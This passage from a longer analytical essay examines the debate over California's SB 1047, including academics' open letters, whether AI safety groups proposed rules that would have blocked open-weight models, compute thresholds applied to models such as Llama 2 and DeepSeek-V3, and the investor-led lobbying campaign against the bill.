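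Other critics also focused on the bill's text. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June 2024 by Answer.AI, a research company that Jeremy Howard co-founded, argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Wiener seemed to intend. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, said that a narrower bill would be more useful.

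Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, made the longest list of drafting complaints and wrote about the bill several times in his newsletter. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) discussed a version from before the August amendments. That version required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had analysed the harms a model might cause. Ng asked how a team could swear to that when leading researchers disagreed about what the harms were. He also imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years after a release, that precautions which had seemed sensible at the time were unreasonable.

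The perjury complaint was somewhat exaggerated, because perjury requires a person to say something they know is false. Ng partly accepted this, noting that relying on expert advice would help show there was no intent to lie. Still, an engineer might well refuse to sign. Wiener removed the threat of perjury in August.

The worry that juries would judge developers in hindsight applies to almost any law based on reasonable behaviour. Supporters of the bill pointed out that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so juries could already judge them this way.

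Ng's best objection to the bill's drafting was that the Frontier Model Division's five-member board could change how much fine-tuning would make someone a developer under the bill. A small team that was exempt one year might therefore need an auditor the next. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which Wiener added in August, largely resolved this problem. Ng also thought the board would attract lobbyists, and that volunteers who build open models couldn't afford to hire any.

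### Objections to any such law

Ng would have opposed the bill however well Wiener had drafted it. In July he told Goldman that the changes so far had not answered his concerns, and after the veto he was delighted. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) wrote that he wished the bill had never reached the governor. He thought it made a "fundamental mistake" by regulating a technology instead of its applications, and that its supporters had based it on science fiction. Amendments to the certificate or the board could not have met either objection.

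He did support other measures, including outlawing non-consensual deepfake pornography, setting standards for marking AI-generated content and government funding for more safety research. He also wanted developers to be more open about their models. The final bill would have required some openness by making them publish redacted safety protocols.

Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a statement that criticised the bill at least as strongly as Li had. Some postdocs and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill, publicised the statement in the week of Li's article but did not say how many people had signed. The Chamber also told its readers that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before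 training, although the Assembly committee had removed that requirement in June.

According to the Chamber, the academics expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing open models, which would harm research. They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" and called the bill's benefits hypothetical. The objection to capability assessment applies beyond SB 1047, because if nobody can assess a model's capabilities scientifically, no law that depends on developers doing so will work well.

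But companies were already doing such assessments and had promised to continue, both to the American government and at a summit in Seoul. Even a crude test can catch a model that gives clear instructions for making a weapon, so the academics' argument is a better reason to distrust a passing result than to avoid testing.

Critics also complained that the exemptions for open-weight models would protect them only in the near term. This was partly an objection to how the bill was drafted. Companies were planning ever larger training runs, so the strongest open models would probably have crossed both of the bill's thresholds within a few years, and the bill raised the $100 million minimum only in line with inflation.

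The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI and has IBM and Meta among its founders, made a similar case in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It granted that Wiener was not aiming at open-source development but said the bill would severely penalise it, and argued that access to weights helps people find and fix weaknesses in both open and closed models. When Newsom was considering a veto, the alliance said the concerns it had raised in May remained. The legislature had by then rewritten the shutdown duty, the rules on fine-tuning and the standard of care, so either the alliance thought these changes inadequate or it mainly objected to model developers having such duties at all.

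### Researchers who supported the bill

On 7 August, the day after Li's article, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of SB 1047. Lessig founded Creative Commons, which had joined other organisations a year earlier in asking the EU to protect open-source AI.

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The four professors emphasised that developers would not need a licence or permission to train a model, would assess the risks themselves, and would not be automatically liable if a catastrophe occurred. They thought catastrophic risks might emerge within years and wrote that AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. They also praised the bill's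 protections for employees who reported safety problems.

Their answer to the fear that start-ups would leave California was convincing. Few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run, and the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so moving the head office would not have helped. They were less convincing when they wrote that companies "should have no issue" with accountability if the risks were science fiction. Audits, protocols and lawyers cost money even if the danger is imaginary. It was also strange that they did not mention open weights, the main issue for many of the bill's academic critics.

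Bengio (2024) filled that gap with a reply to Li in *Fortune* on 15 August, which Wiener's office had helped to place. He said he had always supported open source but didn't consider it good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using to generate sexual images of children on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model. The example shows why a release is permanent, but it doesn't show that the bill would have helped, because the catastrophes it covered didn't include this kind of harm.

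Bengio wrote, more frankly than most supporters, that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than existing ones. He thought a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, should decide how much risk was acceptable. He agreed with Li's call for a "moonshot mentality" to spur AI education and research, but thought such an effort also needed rigorous safety protocols. He hoped further amendments would address some of industry's concerns.

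A larger group of academics wrote to Newsom in early September, after the bill had passed. Their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said they had differing views of the bill and the risks but all wanted him to sign it. Many of them worked with open-weight models every day, and they accepted that the bill might lead companies to withhold some. They considered this reasonable because, they argued, fear of liability would stop a company from releasing a model only if the company itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high.

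That argument assumes that companies can predict what a court will decide. A cautious company that feared an expensive lawsuit might withhold a model it believed to be safe, and the public would lose a useful model with no gain in safety. It is hard to say how often this would have happened, though the reasonable-care standard gave careful developers some protection.

The same academics responded to people who wanted all liability to fall on applications by asking what the "application" is when a terrorist uses a model to cause massive damage. Prosecuting the terrorist would be right, but it would not compensate the victims or give anyone a reason to take precautions earlier.

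On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said the most powerful models might soon give people access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers.

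Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, including 37 who worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Their signatures deserve some weight because it is risky to contradict an employer in public. They also knew what safety testing involved, so their view that it was feasible is useful evidence. But 37 people are a small fraction of those companies' technical staff, and employees stood to benefit from the bill's whistleblower protections.

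### Who signed the September letters

A week after the employees' letter, opponents had gathered 228 entries on an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The first three signatories were Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all computer science professors at Berkeley. The letter predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment, but said the signatories were "all for thoughtful regulation" if it was grounded in evidence and made AI safer.

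Most of the letter's signatories worked in business, though the professors' names made it look academic. The table below sorts the people on both lists by the job title they gave.

| | Veto letter | Academics' letter in support |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 228 | 81 |
| Duplicates | 4 | 0 |
| People | 224 | 81 |
| Professors and lecturers | 10 | 29 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 0 | 7 |
| Students | 8 | 37, all doctoral |
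| Other university staff and researchers | 3 | 8 |
| Company researchers | 11 | 0 |
| Founders and senior executives | About 95 | 0 |
| Investors | 18 | 0 |
| Policy groups | 14 | 0 |
| Others, including engineers | About 65 | 0 |

University staff and students made up 9 per cent of the people who signed the veto letter, and founders and executives made up over 40 per cent. These categories are rough because people could choose which job to list. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, although he also led AI research at Meta. Some of the signatories were colleagues. Six came from Kindo, three of whom signed twice, and seven came from Black Forest Labs, which makes image models.

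The letter's main sentence also closely follows one published earlier in the summer by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both texts predict "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but on small businesses. The professors at the top of the list were therefore endorsing words the firm had already published, though this doesn't prove that the firm wrote the September letter, since anybody could have copied a public text.

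Some signatories left messages for Newsom, which include both kinds of objection. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted him to regulate "use cases" and not make people afraid to release open models. Arun Rao of UCLA, who left a message although his name is missing from the list, wanted rules on specific harms such as deepfakes and self-driving car crashes. Both men objected to any law on general-purpose models. LeCun left no message, but he had already signed LAION's memo in favour of regulating applications.

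Others objected to particular parts of the bill or to its timing. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, disliked certification by outsiders and found the term "reasonable care" unclear. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, took AI risks seriously but thought the term "mass casualty" covered too much. Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, wrote that he wasn't dogmatic but thought the bill was premature.

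Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential for research, including safety research. Siddhartha Jain of the chip maker NVIDIA wrote that open-source developers rely on models from large organisations, which would find it too risky to publish weights under the bill. Neither said whether a different law on developers could avoid this problem. Stoica and Zaharia signed against the bill without leaving messages, so it is unclear whether they would have opposed every similar one.

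Almost three times as many professors signed the academics' letter as the veto letter, but this does not mean that most professors supported SB 1047, because the academics' letter was written for academics while the veto letter was open to everyone. Academic opposition was also broader than the veto letter shows, since Li and presumably many of the people who signed the University of California statement did not sign it.

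The supporters were also unrepresentative of the field. Twenty-eight of the 81 worked or studied at Berkeley, where Russell runs a centre for AI safety research. Two of them, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Only about half of the professors listed a post in computer science or a closely related subject, and five taught law.

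People sign an open letter if they receive it, feel strongly about the issue and don't mind the publicity. Researchers with mild or mixed views rarely sign, and nobody knows how many people saw either letter and declined. The two letters have 102 signatories from universities, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty estimates that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Even if all 102 were machine learning researchers, there would be about one signatory for every 700 attendees.

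The letters show that researchers were divided over the bill, which disproves claims made during the campaign that only investors opposed it and that researchers were united against it. Berkeley's computer scientists were prominent on both sides. Finding out what most of the field thought would require asking a random sample of authors at a conference such as NeurIPS about the bill's main provisions.

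## Whether safety organisations tried to ban open-source AI

Critics had been saying since 2023 that safety organisations wanted to ban open models, at least a year before Joseph Gonzalez wrote that SB 1047 would kill open-source model development. The organisations' defenders usually replied that the proposals covered only a few future systems. In January 2024 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published the post "Many AI Safety Orgs Have Tried to Criminalize Currently-Existing Open-Source AI", arguing that this reply was false.

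1a3orn used "currently-existing" to mean models that were public in January 2024. Most of the proposals on the list came from 2023 and concerned future releases, and few of the groups wanted to recall models already released. 1a3orn claimed that developers could not have released some popular models if the proposed rules had been in force at the time.

People on both sides used the word "ban" for four different things:

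- **A prohibition on release.** The law forbids developers to publish the weights of certain models.
- **Duties that no open release can meet.** The law allows publication in principle but requires, for example, that the developer be able to withdraw every copy.
- **Liability that deters release.** Publication is legal, but the developer may have to pay for what strangers do with the model, so a cautious company keeps the weights private.
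- **A limit on future models only.** The restriction, whatever it is, starts above every model already published.

A limit on future models can be combined with any of the others. A rule can leave every existing model unaffected and still prohibit the open release of the next one, which is partly why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other.

### The Center for AI Safety's 10²³ FLOP threshold

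The most important item on 1a3orn's list came from the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, and the center responded with proposed rules for "powerful AI systems". As 1a3orn quotes the proposal, a system would count as powerful if it met any one of several criteria, including 10²³ training FLOP, 80 billion parameters, and a score above 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

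The center described 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold was lower than GPT-3's training compute. The center also wanted to update the threshold as training methods improved, which would have meant lowering it further.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* gave readers a different account. It said the center's submission supported licences, but that "startups and open source developers would likely be unaffected" because current proposals covered only a few frontier systems such as GPT-4. The same issue linked to news that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open-source language model. That model, Falcon 40B, took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than twice the threshold the center had suggested.

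Nothing suggests the center meant to mislead anyone. The newsletter may have been referring to licensing proposals in general, most of which were narrower. But an open-source developer who compared the two documents had good reason to distrust the reassurance.

Whether the rules amounted to a ban depends on what they would have required of developers above the threshold. The newsletter's examples of licence conditions included security against theft, gradual deployment and an affirmative demonstration that the model was safe. A developer can't deploy a model gradually once anyone can download it, and securing the weights against theft serves little purpose if the developer then publishes them. 1a3orn concluded that the center's requirements would "effectively ban" open release, which is a fair description unless the regulator had been willing to waive conditions for harmless models.

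The center's position changed quickly. SB 1047, which its sister organisation co-sponsored the following February, had a threshold a thousand times higher.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a separate Washington lobbying group founded in 2023. In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2023) called for a federal authority to license frontier AI and for strict liability for severe harms, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. It also claimed its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

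Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, soon found that the group's definition of frontier AI was much broader than this suggested. It covered any model that scored 70 per cent on MMLU or was trained on more than a trillion tokens. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop, but it would have counted because Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was only about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, below even the threshold in the Center for AI Safety's comment.

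Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, responded to the critics by dropping the token test and promising to exempt existing open models, since he said it was intractable to withdraw them. He planned a fast track for clearly harmless models and lighter duties for less capable ones. He also thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe.

Larsen was open about wanting to stop open models from improving. Llama 2, the best open model at the time, scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, and he explained that he had set the threshold just above that score. He thought that if governments halted AI development, somebody might build a dangerous system on top of the best open model, so he wanted the government to be able to stop that model from getting better. This was his personal view, but it is the clearest statement by any of these advocates that restricting open models was a goal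 in itself.

One commenter pointed out that if the rules were to work, they couldn't affect only a few companies for long. If a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and better methods halve the compute required every year, then after ten years a developer would need about a thousandth as much, or 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch dangerous models would then cover many developers. The same argument applies to any compute threshold meant to last, so a limit on future models is less reassuring than it sounds.

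1a3orn, who also took part in the discussion, objected that an agency that had to approve thousands of harmless models would either delay everyone or start approving applications without reading them.

The group then raised its threshold. By January 2024, according to 1a3orn, it had said in an interview that models above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85 per cent on MMLU would be "high risk", and that developers would not be allowed to release them openly. No open model had reached that MMLU score, though Falcon 180B had passed the compute figure. This was an actual ban on open release, set close to the limit of what open models could then do.

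In April the group published a complete model bill, summarised in Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill included criminal as well as civil liability, so it is one of the few proposals to which 1a3orn's word "criminalize" could literally apply. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes catastrophic risk very seriously and wanted to like the bill, went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024).

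Models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, such as Llama 2, would have had no restrictions. Above that, a developer would have had to register its training plans and test the model every month. If the model reached 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks, the developer would have had to stop training and report it as a "high-concern" system. A model at or very near the frontier of AI development would also have counted as high-concern, even if nobody had found a dangerous ability in it.

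Under the bill, a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Officials would score applicants for a weights permit partly on how well they kept the weights from anyone without a permit, and applicants for a deployment permit partly on their plans for monitoring the system, shutting it down and preventing risky fine-tuning. Developers who post weights on a public website cannot do these things. The bill exempted open-source applicants from fees, so its drafters seem to have expected some to apply, but it is hard to see how one with a high-concern model could have scored well.

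Mowshowitz thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low. He also noticed that the agency had to review the thresholds for high-concern systems every year and fix any that were inadequate, but did not have to relax any that had become unnecessary. Existing systems were exempt.

The bill never came close to becoming law. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from the day of the launch, quoted a Politico report that the bill had no sponsors in Congress. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new version, which exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, $1 billion would buy more than a thousand times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model. The new version still required a permit before deployment, but only for systems far larger than any open model of the time.

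### The other groups and the Gladstone report

1a3orn also quotes a proposal from The Future Society, a think tank that advises governments in Europe and the United States, to regulate a middle category of general-purpose models. The category covered models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or scoring between 68 and 88 per cent on MMLU. Llama 2 met both criteria. Providers would have to monitor their models continuously and be able to retract them after deployment. The retraction duty alone would have ruled out publishing the weights. 1a3orn also objected to a requirement for "Absolute Trustworthiness", which 1a3orn interpreted to mean that a model must be incapable of doing anything bad.

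PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted to require government approval for training runs above a certain size, and gave 1 billion parameters as an example threshold. That would have covered several of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which are not generally considered dangerous. The rule would have applied to closed models as well, so PauseAI was trying to stop or slow AI in general. StopAI, a smaller group, went further and wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

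Some of 1a3orn's evidence comes from individuals' remarks. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, wrote that "we can prevent the release of a LLaMA 2!" and called for government action as soon as possible. The head of SaferAI, another non-profit, was comfortable with open models up to about the level of the first LLaMA. These remarks show what some safety advocates wanted, but a social media post is weaker evidence of an organisation's policy than a document it submitted to a government.

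The harshest proposal appeared two months after 1a3orn's post, in an action plan on AI risk that Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote under a contract with the US State Department. The plan recommended licensing large training runs and urged officials to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the group's own bill as corresponding to one part of the plan, and praised Gladstone for contacting more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. But Gladstone was a contractor, and the government never adopted the recommendation.

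Two better-known organisations also took positions that would have restricted open weights, though neither is a major entry on 1a3orn's list. The Future of Life Institute supported the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill to give the US government more control over exports of AI systems, and asked for changes "to avoid loopholes from open publication of model weights". A company that posts a model online has in effect exported it to every country, so closing that loophole would probably have meant forbidding the open release of any model under export control.

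The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later proposed a global compute cap, answered a second NTIA request, this one specifically about open weights. MIRI (2024) argued that nobody could reliably determine a model's capabilities before training or rule out dangerous capabilities afterwards. If so, a requirement to rule out danger before an irreversible release would bar the release of any sufficiently advanced model.

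### Which models the thresholds would have caught

The table below applies three of the thresholds to well-known open-weight models. The compute figures use the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both Chinese, the calculation counts only the fraction of parameters that the model uses for each token.

| Model and release date | Parameters used | Tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10²³? | Above 3 × 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁶? |
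|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
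| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No, narrowly | No |

The Center for AI Safety proposed a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which would have covered every model in the table, including one that was already public at the time. The Center for AI Policy's threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B, which many academics later used, and would have put DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 on opposite sides for no good reason. None of the models comes within a factor of two of 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 1047.

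Kimi K2 also used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, although it was a stronger model. The best open models can therefore keep improving for some time without approaching a high compute threshold. This makes such a threshold less likely to amount to a ban, but also less reliable for catching dangerous models.

### Howard on "deploy" and "release"

SB 1047 set its threshold above every existing model. Asterisk's explainer *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* estimated that even GPT-4 and Claude Opus fell below it. The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical of the bill at first, partly because people on Twitter were saying it would ban open-source AI. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that critics had misrepresented it and that it was "a pretty good bill".

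In June 2024, Jeremy Howard complained in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the bill used the words "deploy" and "release" without defining them. He proposed that releasing a model should mean giving other people its weights and code, and deploying one should mean running a system that uses it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Large companies mostly deploy models without releasing them, so he argued that a law on release would fall almost entirely on open developers.

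Howard thought the bill could have either of two bad results. On one reading, it would cover almost nothing. It defined an AI model as something that infers how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard doubted that this covered a base model, the product of the main training run, because a base model only predicts the next word. The fine-tuned systems that people use would meet the definition, but fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the total compute, so by itself it would fall far below the compute threshold.

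Howard argued that if a court or the legislature decided that base models were covered after all, the law would block every open model above the threshold. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and he said a general-purpose model can't be made safe, because anyone can change what it does. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Somebody fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state.

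Howard later added a correction after staff of the Assembly's privacy committee told him that the definition was originally meant for AI systems and that its use for models was an error. He thought this supported his view that the law should regulate systems. The correction suggests that his first scenario depended on a drafting error, which a court might well have disregarded and the legislature could easily have fixed. But it doesn't show that Wiener had intended to regulate only deployment, and the bill still placed duties on model developers.

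Wiener had written in an open letter, which Howard quotes, that he deliberately drafted the bill so that open-source developers could comply, and that almost all of them would face "literally no requirements at all". Those training models more powerful than any yet released would have to test for a few extremely hazardous capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found one.

Wiener was right about most open-source developers, as the table shows, and Howard's second scenario overstates what the bill required. Developers had to provide reasonable assurance against a few kinds of catastrophe, not proof that a model could never do harm. Fine-tuning can reverse a model's answers about Taiwan with little compute because the training data already included both sides of the argument. It is unlikely to teach a model how to make a pathogen, so a developer could test for that knowledge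 and release a model that lacked it.

Howard was right, however, about models that fail the test. He pointed out that a developer can install safeguards in a system it runs but has no equivalent for weights it gives away. In his letter, Wiener offered "reasonable safeguards" as the remedy, but an open developer has hardly any for such models. SB 1047 therefore probably did prohibit the open release of models with hazardous capabilities in practice, and many of its supporters would have said that this was the purpose.

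Howard proposed regulating the deployment of models, including inside companies, but not their release. Like his 2023 proposal to regulate uses, this would do little to stop a terrorist who had downloaded the model.

### Where each proposal falls

| Proposal | Kind of restriction | Would it have affected the release of Llama 2 70B? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Duties an open release could hardly meet | Yes |
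| Center for AI Policy, first draft, 2023 | Licence that officials could refuse, plus strict liability | Yes, until the group dropped the token test |
| The Future Society | Duties no open release could meet | Yes |
| PauseAI | Government approval for training, open or closed | Yes |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Prohibition on release | Yes |
| Center for AI Policy, January 2024 | Prohibition on release above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
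| Gladstone AI, March 2024 | Possible criminal prohibition for "powerful" models | Depends on where officials drew the line |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Duties no open release could meet, for high-concern systems | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Future models only; liability for careless release, and duties hard to meet if a model is dangerous | No |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Future models only; audit and permit | No |

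The comparison supports 1a3orn's central claim that several safety organisations proposed rules that would have stopped or seriously hindered the release of models people were using in January 2024. It was therefore wrong to say that safety groups had only ever wanted to restrict a few future models. But the word "criminalize" in the title is too strong for most of the proposals, since few of them made publishing weights a crime. The title also doesn't describe SB 1047, the bill that most researchers were arguing about a few months later.

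### How representative the list was

1a3orn called the list partial and said that not all safety organisations wanted such rules, though "a disturbing number" did. The list covered only four organisations in detail, and they differed a lot in importance. The Center for AI Safety was well funded and had organised the extinction statement, while the Center for AI Policy was new and said it was short of money. Larsen acknowledged that some senior people he had consulted were pessimistic about the project, partly because they thought it might make political blunders or polarise the debate.

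Other people who took catastrophic risk seriously wanted much higher thresholds or none at all. "Frontier AI Regulation" had used 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold, with at most minimal rules for somewhat smaller open models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, the economist Samuel Hammond wrote that deploying powerful AI in a trustworthy and accountable way was vitally important to "the future of humanity". He told the agency to reserve licences and outside audits for the most powerful systems, especially ones that did not exist yet. He was responding to the same request as the Center for AI Safety, so a narrower approach was available at the time.

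Some of the strongest opposition came from people close to the safety movement. 1a3orn believed that open models were increasingly vital to safety research, and warned on LessWrong that restricting language models might leave the world with more dangerous kinds of AI agent and fewer harmless systems to study. Dawn Song, who had signed the extinction statement, also co-wrote the paper on marginal risk.

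Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". He thought the few whose policies were incompatible with open weights treated the harm to open weights as collateral damage. That fits PauseAI, which wanted to restrict closed models just as much, and probably the Center for AI Safety, which, judging by its newsletter, had not noticed how many open models its threshold would cover. Larsen was an exception, because he looked up the MMLU score of the best open model and set his threshold just above it.

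## How far industry and investors drove the opposition

Open-source developers had their own reasons to distrust safety organisations, but investors ran the loudest campaign against SB 1047. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covered the bill in 2024, blamed its defeat on investors and AI companies. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, thought safety advocates had helped create their own opposition by attacking open models. Neither explanation shows how many academics would have objected if nobody had campaigned.

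### The campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI. By the start of July 2024 it had launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and a warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Y Combinator, which funds new start-ups, organised a letter from founders at about the same time. Both firms also hired lobbyists close to Newsom. According to The American Prospect, Y Combinator had never formally lobbied in California before. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's Covid rules.

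The two firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies and said the bill would help market leaders keep out competitors. But both owned shares in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The market leaders also showed little sign of wanting the bill. IBM opposed it, Google opposed it unless it was amended further, and Meta told lawmakers it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI joined the opponents in August. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to trade groups that were lobbying against it, though companies don't always agree with their trade groups. The main exceptions were Anthropic, which decided after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, who endorsed it.

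In August the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll in which 46 per cent of likely voters opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it. According to the question wording, which Lovely obtained, pollsters told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, but did not mention the $100 million threshold. The bill's supporters had polls with more favourable wording and results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70 per cent support after asking about safety tests and liability for companies that failed to take "appropriate precautions". A poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found 77 per cent support, and Transformer quoted that figure without saying who had commissioned the poll. None of these polls measured researchers' opinions.

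CalChamber didn't update its case much as the bill changed. In its veto request of 6 September, it still complained of liability "regardless of culpability", three weeks after Wiener had adopted the reasonable-care standard (CalChamber, 2024). A week earlier, eight other organisations had sent Newsom a joint letter, announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Most were business or free-market groups, but one, Context Fund, had criticised the July version of the bill for its effect on open models.

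The AI Alliance is harder to classify because its members include universities as well as Meta and IBM. Almost all the examples in its statement against the bill, such as Meta's Llama 3 and an IBM model built with NASA, came from companies. The statement mentioned member universities in only one sentence and named none of them, so it is weak evidence of what their professors believed. The Alliance did ask that developers' duties be limited to cases where the developers had control, which many academics would have supported. Wiener accepted this limit for the shutdown duty but not for misuse.

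Some opponents thought their own side was badly organised. The investment firm Air Street complained in Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that safety groups had produced research and specific proposals while their critics posted memes on X: "One side has just not shown up to the fight". The firm was discussing wording that the legislature removed in early June, so its complaint probably describes the spring better than the months that followed. By December, Brice (2024) was calling the campaign a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner and one of the campaign's most forceful voices, told an audience at a *Fortune* event that he was tired of investors leading the debate.

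Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (Jacobin, 2024) attributes the veto to an industry pressure campaign. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The lobbyists had access to Newsom and he did what they wanted, which doesn't establish that he would have signed the bill without them.

### Prison, start-ups and kill switches

Several of the campaign's claims were false. Y Combinator's letter said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this a scare tactic, because the offense at issue was perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. A commentary from the Brookings think tank, *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), agreed with him.

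In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the firm that led the campaign, also accepted that he was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. It complained, more defensibly, that executives would have to swear to judgement calls about unlikely disasters. The trade group Chamber of Progress defended the prison claim anyway in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, arguing that the bill mentioned perjury, which Californian law punishes with prison.

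The claims about start-ups were more mixed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised over $100 million, but the bill counted what a developer spent on computing to train one model, which is a much harder threshold to reach. The firm also said that the bill covered fine-tuning whatever the cost, which was technically right because Wiener didn't add the $10 million minimum until two weeks later. But to be covered, the fine-tuning still had to use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about $30 million of computing if 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million.

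The letter then warned that at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. Its figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were for the compute used to train those models from scratch. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, so the figures are not evidence that anyone was close to the threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz had also claimed that the bill required developers to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. Lovely replied in *Lies and deception*, an article written with Transformer, that the bill had only ever required "reasonable assurance". Both claims were wrong. The February version set a stricter standard than reasonable assurance, but it did not require proof.

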